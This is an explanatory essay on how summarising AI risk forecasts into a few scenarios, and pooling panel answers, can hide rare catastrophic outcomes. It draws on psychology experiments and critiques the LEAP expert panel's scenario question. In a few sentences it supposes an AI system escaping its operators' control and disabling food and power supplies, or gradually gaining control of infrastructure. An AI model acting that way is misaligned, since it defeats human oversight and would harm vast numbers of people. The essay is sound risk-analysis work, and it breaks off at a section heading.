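# When summarising AI risk forecasts into a few scenarios hides the tails

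## Forecasts, scenarios and tails: the basic ideas

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence usually reach governments and companies as summaries. Researchers survey experts or run models to collect hundreds of separate judgments about what might happen and how likely it is. Someone then condenses these into scenarios, commonly three to five, each with a name and a few pages of narrative. One worry is that these summaries tend to leave out rare and very harmful outcomes.

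In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly. If progress up to 2030 is rapid, the median forecast is already 1% by 2030, and 10% by 2100.

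Suppose a ministry then hires writers to turn the answers of a panel like this one, which gives the catastrophe a 1% chance, into a report with four scenarios: a slowdown, steady growth, mass automation and severe disruption. Each scenario fairly describes something many panellists expect. None of them includes the death of a tenth of humanity, so a minister who reads only the report will not learn that the panel thought it possible.

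### The terms

A *probability distribution* divides 100% of a forecaster's belief among the possible outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average they gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture and 11% to one like that of the rise of humans, which leaves 30% for smaller impacts. These numbers are degrees of belief, because there are no past AI transitions to count. Under the method Kaplan and Garrick describe in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), someone who thinks an event is 1% likely is as confident of it as of drawing one of the ten lowest numbers from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons.

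The *tail* is the part of a distribution that contains extreme, low-probability outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick give an example from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by rail. The chance that an accident on a 1,000-mile shipment gives at least 1,000 people a small dose of radiation is about 1 in 85,000. For a dose a million times larger, it is about 4 in a billion.

Whether an event belongs in the tail depends on the threshold for "extreme". LEAP's experts also considered a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, sets its threshold for catastrophe at harms such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In 18 of 24 risk areas, those experts saw at least a 10% chance of crossing that threshold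 within five years. Depending on the threshold, a "catastrophe" can be more likely than not or have a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the word tells readers little unless the threshold is given.

A *catastrophic branch* is a possible course of events that ends in very large harm. For instance, an AI system might escape its operators' control and disable food and power supplies on several continents, killing more than a tenth of humanity.

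A *scenario* is a description of a possible future, with or without a probability. *Useful Global-Change Scenarios* (Parson, 2008) defines scenarios by their purpose, which is to inform decisions under uncertainty. "AI progress stalls in 2028 and most office jobs survive" could be the starting point for one. A *scenario set* is the few scenarios that a report presents together as its picture of the future, such as the four AI trajectories drawn up for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). Guides often recommend limiting a set to three to five scenarios at most, to avoid confusing people, according to *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019).

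*Expected loss* is the sum, over all outcomes, of probability times harm. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and harm *x*ᵢ, then

E = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*x*ₙ.

A 1% chance of 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity, contributes 8 million expected deaths. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that tail events belong in the calculation because they move the mean. But the mean alone doesn't show whether any of the expected harm comes from tail events. Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They prefer to keep the whole list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage, and to plot the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Expected loss includes the tail's contribution but doesn't show how probability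 is spread across levels of damage. A scenario set without probabilities can show how severe an extreme case would be, if it includes one, but not how much that case adds to the expected loss.

### Two things called "the tail"

In an invented example, two panels of 100 forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe. On the first panel, everyone says 1%. On the second, 95 say zero and five say 20%. Both averages are 1%, so the panels look identical in a report that gives only the average. But everyone on the first panel agrees that the catastrophe is improbable, while a minority on the second think it is a serious prospect. We call the first case an *agreed tail* and the second a *minority tail*.

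A summary can omit either kind of tail. Writers who pick the four futures that panellists find most likely will omit an agreed tail, because every panellist ranks it near the bottom. Writers omit a minority tail when they look for consensus or report the median, which is zero on the divided panel.

Such splits do occur. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and had them look for the reasons. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records), put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 150 times the second, and any figure in between would represent neither group. Because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement, the gap cannot show how common such splits are. It does suggest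 some caution about medians like the 1% from LEAP, which would stay the same if a third of the panel had answered 20%.

### From a forecaster to a reader

A judgment passes through five stages: asking, pooling, reducing, writing and reading.

The problem can start with how the question is asked. In its first wave, LEAP asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then revised both the report and its announcement after critics objected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. For an unlikely outcome, the predicted share can be far from the probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance may sensibly predict, as a single best guess, that hardly anyone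 will choose it in 2030.

Pooling combines many people's answers into one forecast, and pooling rules differ in how much a minority's high answers affect the result. Reducing then narrows the possible futures to a few scenarios. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that began with 14 features of the AI future, such as who leads development and how fast capability grows. Together, these features have 47 possible values, which combine into 15,116,544 different futures. The researchers surveyed experts on each feature, used a computational method to find four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the forecasts, and wrote a narrative for each. A future that few respondents leaned towards forms no cluster, so it is unlikely to become one of the four scenarios, however much harm it would do.

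How a scenario is written matters because a story usually has one ending. A scenario that covers outcomes from a bad recession to social collapse may well end with the recession. Readers then make their own changes to the scenario. Parson notes that the makers of scenarios from large assessments lose control of them and cannot ensure that the assumptions and qualifications are passed on with them.

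Readers can overestimate the probability of a tail as well as ignore it. Wheatcroft and colleagues quote a manager at National Grid, the British energy network company, who said in 2014 that the firm liked to believe each of its scenarios was "equally plausible". Anyone who takes that phrase literally for a set of four scenarios will give each a 25% chance, including an extreme case that the scenario writers might privately have put at 2%.

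### Omitted, absorbed, underweighted

Authors can lose a branch in three ways. They *omit* it when they leave it out of the set of scenarios. They *absorb* it when they merge it into a milder scenario, adding the branch's probability to that scenario but none of its harm. They *underweight* it when they include it but give it too little probability.

The ministry's report can illustrate all three. Suppose the panel's full distribution, again with invented numbers, is a slowdown (30% probability, no deaths), steady growth (40%, 1,000 deaths), mass automation (20%, 10,000 deaths), severe disruption (9%, 100,000 deaths) and catastrophe (1%, 800 million deaths).

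| Version (invented numbers) | Severe disruption | Catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's distribution | 9% | 1% | 8,011,400 |
| Omitted, other four scaled up to 100% | 9.1% | absent | about 11,500 |
| Absorbed into severe disruption | 10% | absent | 12,400 |
| Underweighted by a factor of ten | 9.9% | 0.1% | 812,300 |

The catastrophe accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths in the panel's distribution, so omitting it and absorbing it lower the total by almost the same amount. Absorption is harder to detect because the probabilities still add up to 100% without rescaling, and the authors can truthfully reply that "severe disruption" covers the worst cases. Underweighting keeps the catastrophe visible but still removes nine tenths of the expected deaths.

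### What scenarios are for

Whether a missing branch is a mistake depends on what the scenarios are for, and practitioners have disagreed about that for decades. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the method to Herman Kahn, who wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force in the 1950s. Kahn wanted officers to see that events could go many ways, and saw no need for probabilities. Pierre Wack, who made scenario planning famous at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, rejected probabilities because they would make his stories look like forecasts. Analysts at the Battelle research institute, by contrast, took up to 24 factors, gave each possible outcome a starting probability, and had experts judge how each outcome would affect the others. Software then ranked the resulting scenarios by how often they came up.

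Battelle's scenarios represent a distribution, so they have to cover everything that could happen. Wheatcroft and colleagues warn that this is often hard to achieve, and they regard a set's probabilities as ill-defined if it leaves gaps. Critics of a famous reactor safety study had raised the same problem, saying they feared the accidents that nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and giving it a probability like any other entry. If a set is meant to represent a distribution but omits a branch that the forecasters put at 1%, the set is wrong, and anyone with the original forecasts can measure the error.

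Kahn's and Wack's scenarios test plans against contrasting futures. Bank stress tests are a modern example. For 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) set out to estimate what 32 large banks would lose in a recession with 10% unemployment, a fall of about 30% in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. The board stresses that its scenarios "are not forecasts", and the IPCC (2023), the United Nations' climate panel, describes its own scenarios similarly. The test includes a recession this deep because it is severe, regardless of how likely it is. If the board leaves out a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, that is a reasonable choice about scope, since no amount of bank capital would help, and it doesn't misreport anyone's beliefs.

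The choice of scenarios can also be poor. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want AI planning to work like defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They warn against anchoring plans on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". A set of scenarios meant for testing plans is inadequate if it contains only such futures. Refusing to state probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because, as Wheatcroft and colleagues observe, an analyst who drops a scenario for being unlikely has already made an unstated judgment of probability.

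In practice the two jobs overlap. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, puts likelihoods outside its scope but also offers its five scenarios as a "shared baseline" for British government thinking. Parson thinks climate scenario teams copied corporate planners' habit of withholding probabilities. In corporate planning, the users help to build the scenarios and can ask what they mean, which a large public readership cannot do.

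Parson thinks stating probabilities would help keep the tail from being left out or overlooked, and calls this the strongest reason for stating them, presumably because authors can include a worst case marked "1%" without seeming to predict it. The Shell school expects the opposite. According to Millett, they argue that probabilities draw managers to the most likely future, when the least likely is sometimes the most threatening. Millett, who ran more than 100 projects, mostly with Battelle's method, replies that managers without probabilities tend to favour whatever suits their company's culture and wishes. They all argue from experience as practitioners and offer no measurements.

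### When a loss is systematic

A single scenario set may lack a catastrophic branch for a good reason or through carelessness. Suppression would be systematic if, across many summaries, the extreme outcome was omitted more often than it was exaggerated. To show this, researchers need a record of what the forecasters believed before anyone summarised their views, and they need to count the sets that exaggerated the extreme outcome as well as those that omitted it. If the two errors were equally likely, 15 or more of 20 sets would omit it only about 2% of the time. Even that figure would make the evidence look stronger than it is, because it assumes the sets are independent, and scenario teams copy one another's methods.

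Parson writes that scenarios "rarely consider extremes". He gives the example of worldwide development failure, whose effect on emissions no public scenario had examined at the time. The claim dates from 2008, concerns climate and related environmental change, and rests on the collective judgment of the expert team he led. It is good evidence that the published sets left out extremes, but it doesn't show whether the people behind those sets had given the extremes any probability. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the tails were lost when the scenarios were made or were never in the forecasts.

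## How a list of scenarios changes the probabilities people give

Forecasters seldom have an exact probability in mind before someone asks for one. They work it out when they see the question, which often comes with a list of possible answers. Experiments since the 1970s show that the list affects the probabilities people give. They give too little probability to outcomes the list leaves out, and often too much to unlikely outcomes it names. So a panel's forecasts are an imperfect record of its members' beliefs even before anyone summarises them. The same effects apply to readers of a finished report, who see its scenarios as a list.

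### When a branch is missing

In the best-known experiment, from 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein drew a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways a system can fail, for a car that won't start. It had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Under each branch they listed more specific causes. They asked people to imagine 100 cars that wouldn't start and say how many belonged under each branch.

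People who saw the full tree put about 8% of cases under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had attributed 39% of cases. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Most of the missing probability went to the named branches that remained, with the battery's share rising from 26% to 43%.

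Experienced mechanics did better, but when they saw a shortened tree, the probability they gave to "other" rose only about half as much as it should have. This failure is usually called *pruning bias*. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a later experiment with a similar result: people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but they also didn't fully adjust for what was missing.

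Applying this result to AI takes some care because the researchers removed common faults, which together made up more than a third of all cases. If a list omitted a catastrophe that a panel puts at 1%, and everyone forgot it, the "other" category would be only one percentage point too low, which an experiment like this one would probably not detect. The experiment shows that people overlook what a list omits, but not how much of a very small probability they overlook.

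An explanation came in 1994, when the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support, *s*(*A*), which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that *A* is true rather than *B* is

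P(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

Now suppose *A* is a broad description, such as "natural causes", that covers two narrower ones, *A*₁ and *A*₂. The theory's main assumption is that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂).

Splitting a broad description into its parts, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, reminds people of cases they would have missed. In one of their studies, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

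In an invented example, a panel sees a list of AI futures that ends with "something else". The named futures have a combined support of 98 and "something else" has a support of 2, so the panel gives "something else" a probability of 2%. The organisers then replace it with three entries: a pandemic designed with AI's help, a loss of control over AI systems, and anything else. If each has a support of 2, together they get 6/104, or 5.8%. The panel's estimate for the same set of outcomes has nearly tripled, although it has learned nothing new about AI.

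Longer lists seem to raise people's estimates even when the list gives no hint about which outcomes the researcher thinks matter. Tversky and Koehler asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples have exactly that many children. Everyone could see that the digit had nothing to do with family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

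People with practical experience make the same kind of error. In one exercise, 32 men who had planned real searches judged whether a fictional missing person was still inside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability that the person was outside. An AI panel whose list covers only the usual futures may similarly give too low a probability to the futures it leaves out.

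*From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), which tests the theory on travel decisions, calls the unpacking effect robust. In its first study, people estimated higher carbon emissions when the researchers broke the description into parts. The formula itself is less certain. It implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that such pairs sometimes added up to more than that and sometimes to less. Even a yes-or-no question about catastrophe may therefore get a different answer if the organisers ask for the probability of avoiding it.

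### When an unlikely branch has its own line

A list can also inflate the tail. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen set out the evidence in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005). They propose that a typical person starts with an *ignorance prior*, which gives every option on the list the same probability (25% each for four options, 10% each for ten), then adjusts towards what they actually believe, but not far enough. Their answer therefore depends on how the possibilities were divided up, an effect called *partition dependence*.

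Fox and Clemen demonstrated in five studies that the way a list divides up the possibilities biases the probabilities people give, both for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, so knowing how to elicit probabilities doesn't fully protect against it either.

Earlier studies by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that the wording of a question can change the probabilities people give, even without a list. Asking how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is hottest or that it isn't, and an ignorance prior of one half. If the question about the same event is instead how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, people are more likely to think of seven days and start from one seventh.

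These studies have held up fairly well. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025) repeated several of them with 603 people and reports a mostly successful replication, though with weaker effects. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". Letting people answer with a range doesn't necessarily remove the effect. In two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability, and their answers still depended on how the researchers had divided the options.

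A simple formula captures the idea. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the options are equally likely. If *p* is what a person would say without the bias, *K* is the number of options and *w* is the weight on the equal split, then

judged probability = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* / *K*.

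Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster really thinks a catastrophe is 1% likely and that the equal split has a weight of one fifth. The forecaster's answer then varies with the list as follows.

| Options on the list (invented numbers) | Equal share for catastrophe | Probability the forecaster gives |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 50% | 10.8% |
| Catastrophe and three milder scenarios | 25% | 5.8% |
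| Catastrophe and nine milder scenarios | 10% | 2.8% |
| Three kinds of catastrophe and three milder scenarios | 50% in total | 10.8% in total |

All four answers are too high, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. In the last row, the writers tripled the number of catastrophic entries without claiming that catastrophe is more likely. Someone could raise or lower a panel's estimate, deliberately or by accident, by choosing how finely to divide each kind of outcome.

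The same process can produce both this result and the fault-tree result, although they look like opposites. An "other" branch gets one share of the starting probability however many faults it contains. That share was far too small for everything that belonged in the branch after the researchers removed three common faults from the tree, but one share is far too large for a single rare catastrophe. Fox and Clemen connect their findings to the fault-tree work, and say that earlier explanations of pruning bias, including the idea that named events come to mind more easily, cannot fully account for what they found.

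Readers of a scenario report will probably overlook a catastrophe that has no entry of its own. If it is one of four scenarios without stated probabilities, some readers will start from 25% and may not move far, much like the manager at National Grid who treated the company's scenarios as equally plausible. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider anticipated this problem in 2001. He had urged the team writing a set of emissions scenarios for the IPCC to state probabilities, because policy analysts would otherwise have to work out implicit ones themselves. The team declined and expressed "no preference" among its scenarios. Critics have since made a related complaint about RCP8.5, a very high-emissions pathway that many readers took to be the expected future.

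### Why a detailed story seems more likely

The entries in a scenario report are usually narratives, and the added detail in a narrative can also make an outcome seem more likely. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. A second group judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations, and their average was 0.47%.

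The invasion and the break together cannot be more likely than the break alone, because every case of both is also a case of the break. But the invasion gives a reason for the break, which makes it easier to believe in, and adding that cause more than tripled the forecasters' estimate. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy* and report it in both lay people and experts. The forecasting study is one of the more useful pieces of evidence for AI risk forecasting, because its subjects were professional forecasters and the event was a rare geopolitical disaster.

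Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. The effect can reverse when the event is hard to imagine. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues described a fictional disease to students and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to get it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

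That limit may matter for AI. A wave of office redundancies is easy to picture, but an AI system gradually gaining control over infrastructure is harder. Readers who are asked to imagine the AI system gaining control, and can't, could lower their estimate of its probability. This extrapolates from a made-up disease to a very different subject, and it would be worth testing.

In 2008 the engineer Granger Morgan and the physicist David Keith turned these findings into a criticism of scenario planning in general. Morgan argues in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections* that detailed storylines without probabilities often narrow people's thinking, although planners often say that scenarios broaden it. The more detail a storyline has, the more probable it seems, and the harder people find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. After reading four detailed storylines,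 people may mistake them for the whole range of possible futures.

People's ranges tend to be too narrow to begin with. Researchers can measure this with the *surprise index*. They ask for a range that should contain the true answer 98% of the time, then count how often it doesn't. The ideal score is 2%. Morgan summarises 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions in total, and concludes that people almost everywhere give ranges that are too narrow. He also reports that Lynn Kaack, a doctoral student, was finding that statistical prediction intervals for the US Energy Information Administration's coal forecasts were considerably wider than the range of the agency's own scenarios. This is evidence that the extremes in a real scenario set were not extreme enough, though it concerns one fuel and one agency.

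In a handbook chapter, the psychologist Larry Gregory wrote that one advantage of scenarios is that practitioners can use them to strengthen a group's expectation that an event will occur. He added that scenarios can also weaken existing expectations and make clients more committed to a course of action. Morgan was troubled by this passage but thinks Gregory is almost certainly right. If so, a set of scenarios without probabilities can still shift the probabilities its readers give, and its authors may not notice in which direction.

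Not all the evidence supports Morgan. In experiments published in 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that working with several contrasting scenarios could lead people to widen their ranges. When the scenarios were too extreme to be believable, people did not widen their ranges in the same way. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Morgan is mostly concerned with readers who receive a few finished stories, while Schoemaker's subjects used scenarios to question an estimate they had already made. But the finding also suggests that readers who find a catastrophe scenario absurd may dismiss it and keep their original range.

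Morgan's alternative to writing stories is *bounding analysis*. Analysts choose a quantity, such as national electricity demand, and list every development they can think of that might make it very high. They make a second list for very low values, then repeatedly criticise and revise both. For AI, the quantity might be the number of deaths AI systems cause by 2050. This makes the search for extremes the main task, whereas a scenario team might reach them only after settling on three or four central futures. The method still relies on someone thinking of the relevant developments, which is where the mechanics with the shortened fault tree went wrong.

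### LEAP's three-scenario question

These effects bear on one of the most prominent recent surveys of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel had 339 experts at its launch, and its first survey, in 2025, included a question about the general speed of AI progress. The text panellists saw, which the paper reproduces, described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030.

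In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and a household robot can load a dishwasher with occasional human help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and draft novels that a mainstream publisher would accept. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months, and a single agent can write a prize-worthy novel and negotiate its film contract. A capability counted only if some AI system could do the task reliably and at no more than a human professional's cost.

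On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as "best matching the general level of AI progress" and 28% the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. These figures are predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities of the scenarios. Murphy and colleagues usually report medians, but they used averages here because each person's three answers add up to 100%, and so do the averages.

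The words "best matching" matter because no real future will match every detail of a scenario. Morgan makes the general point that an exact path through a continuous range of futures has a probability of zero, and that forecasters can attach probabilities only to intervals. Asking for the best match turns each description into something like an interval, and in this sense the three options cover every possible future. A panellist who expects AI progress to stop completely should count that future as slow, the nearest option, and one who expects AI far beyond human ability by 2029 should count that as rapid.

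The scenarios cover extreme outcomes by counting each one under the closest match. If an AI system escaped control in 2029 and killed a tenth of humanity, the closest match would be the rapid scenario, which mentions new cancer cures and award-winning albums but no harm. A panellist who thinks this catastrophe is 5% likely and one who thinks it impossible could both answer 23% for rapid progress, and nobody could tell from their answers that they disagreed. The organisers also plan to settle the question by surveying a panel in December 2030. A large enough catastrophe might prevent that survey, so forecasters have little to gain from taking that outcome into account.

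The public criticism in November 2025 was mostly about the slow end of the scale. One critic objected that even the slowest option described very fast progress by the standards of the time, which left no option for stagnation or modest improvement. He pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a website whose users tend to expect rapid AI progress, did not expect household robots like those in the slow scenario until 2032. His main worry was *anchoring*, in which a number or description that people see first pulls their answers towards it. Panellists who see three levels of ambitious progress may take the middle one as normal.

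One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that the results should carry the "best matching" qualifier. He said panellists were sophisticated enough to understand that it included slower and faster futures, and noted that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. He said the question was "not designed to capture the extreme possibilities for AI progress", by which he meant anything above or below its scale, and that he would not use it to form a view about them. Covering more possibilities would have required many more scenarios, he said, and longer surveys tire people and lower the quality of their answers. The team had tried versions with a section on current capabilities, but this also added to the burden on respondents.

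The reply is reasonable as a defence of a survey with many questions. No single item can cover everything, and an expert who takes 44 minutes to complete a survey, the median for this panel, has limited patience for a tenth scenario. The reply is weaker on anchoring, because the "best matching" wording settles where each future belongs, but the three descriptions can still influence how likely people think each future is. The respondents' sophistication isn't a full answer either, since Fox and Clemen found partition dependence among leading decision analysts.

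We can't tell from the actual figures how much the list biased the answers. An equal split between three options would give each 33%, and the answers of 23%, 49% and 28% are not very far from that. If the equal split had half the weight in the formula above (again an invented number), the 23% for rapid progress would correspond to an unbiased answer of about 13%. If there were no bias, the unbiased answer would also be 23%. To learn which is nearer the truth, the organisers would have to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen parts of the panel. The author said that LEAP was already testing how framing affects its results.

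An earlier survey shows how large such differences can be, even among specialists. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and when they would be able to do every *occupation*. Researchers put the date for a 50% chance 69 years later for occupations than for tasks, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Anyone who saw only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect that the other was so different. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs.

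Another LEAP question, which uses Nate Silver's scale, covers a wider range of outcomes. The scale has six levels, from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans, and panellists give each level a probability directly. The organisers consider the levels too subjective to resolve, so nobody can ever mark the answers right or wrong. The top level also doesn't separate catastrophe from benefit, since an event that "alters the fate of the planet" could be the best thing that ever happened to humanity or the worst.

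Most of LEAP's questions are about quantities, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI. For these, panellists give a median and the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues then fit a smooth curve through the three numbers to get a complete distribution. The shape of the curve determines how probability is spread within the top and bottom quarters, and they warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails. Two panellists who give the same three numbers get identical curves, even if one considers an extreme outcome impossible and the other thinks it 5% likely.

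### Asking about very small probabilities

Asking about the catastrophe directly, as LEAP did in 2026, can remedy this, but people find it hard to express very small probabilities, and their answers depend heavily on the response format.

The Forecasting Research Institute found an extreme case in 2023, when it surveyed members of the public about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of known risks, such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million respectively, a ratio of 600,000.

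With a world population of 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. The choice of scenarios could not change an estimate of expected loss by much more than this difference.

The smaller number isn't necessarily the more considered one, because the format and the examples changed together and the results can't show how much each contributed. One reason to favour the smaller number is that 1% looks like the smallest ordinary answer on a percentage scale, so someone who thinks an event barely possible may write 1% or 2% and mean "almost never". The other format lets them write any number they like, but its examples could have pulled answers down. Most people have never compared human extinction with lightning, and a list of accidents that kill one person at a time may be a poor guide to it. The results do show that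 many people had no stable probability in mind.

Rewards for accuracy help less here than elsewhere. LEAP scores probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If someone believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*, their expected score rises by (*q* − *p*)². Reporting 50% when one believes 40% raises it by 0.01. Reporting 1% when one believes 0.01% raises it by only about 0.0001, although the second answer is wrong by a factor of 100 and the first by a factor of only 1.25. Forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, but they have almost no financial reason to work out whether a catastrophe has a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

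The author who defended LEAP's scenario question regards the extinction result as a problem of measuring low probabilities, separate from how a question describes its options. The distinction is fair, and the public's answers in 2023 are weak evidence of the size of the effect among specialists, who have often thought about the subject for years. Domain knowledge reduces both pruning bias and partition dependence, and may well reduce this effect too. A survey could test this by randomly assigning half of an expert panel to each format and showing both halves the same examples.

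## Combining many forecasts into one estimate

To publish a single estimate of catastrophic risk, a report has to combine a panel's forecasts. The usual methods give similar results when the forecasts are close together. But forecasts of AI catastrophe often differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the choice of method alone can then change the published estimate several-fold.

### Ten forecasts of one catastrophe

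Suppose *n* forecasters give probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ that an event will happen. The *linear pool* is their average:

*p* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*.

An organiser who trusts some forecasters more than others can replace the equal shares of 1/*n* with weights that add up to 1.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers stand in order, or the average of the two middle ones if *n* is even. For a *trimmed mean*, the organiser drops the *k* lowest and the *k* highest answers and averages the rest. If *p*₍₁₎ is the lowest answer and *p*₍ₙ₎ the highest,

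*p* = (*p*₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + *p*₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (*n* − 2*k*).

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* that the median is the most extreme kind of trimming, because it drops everything except the centre.

The *geometric mean of odds* works on a different scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The organiser converts each answer to odds *o*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), multiplies them, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back:

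*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), and *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*).

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as a rise from 1% to 10%.

The ten members of an invented panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 20 and 50%. The table shows the combined estimate under each rule, before and after one member's answer changes.

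| Rule (invented panel) | Estimate | If the 50% answer were 90% | If the 0.1% answer were one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.3% | 12.3% | 8.3% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Median | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

For a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the linear pool implies about 66 million expected deaths and the median 12 million.

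The two most worried panellists account for 85% of the linear pool but barely affect the median, which would still be 1.5% if both had said 3%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to the lowest forecasts. It halves when one sceptic moves from one in a thousand to one in a million. A single answer of zero makes it zero, even if the other nine panellists expect a catastrophe, so analysts usually remove zeros before using it.

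The linear pool preserves the minority's probability but hides the disagreement, as with the two earlier panels of 100. It doesn't show that nobody here gave an answer between 5% and 20%.

When every forecaster gives the same answer, all four rules return it, so pooling keeps a tail that everyone agrees on but may lose one that only a minority forecasts. On the divided panel of 100, only five people gave the catastrophe any chance, so the median, the geometric mean of odds, and a trimmed mean that drops five answers from each end are all zero.

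### Forecasts of a quantity

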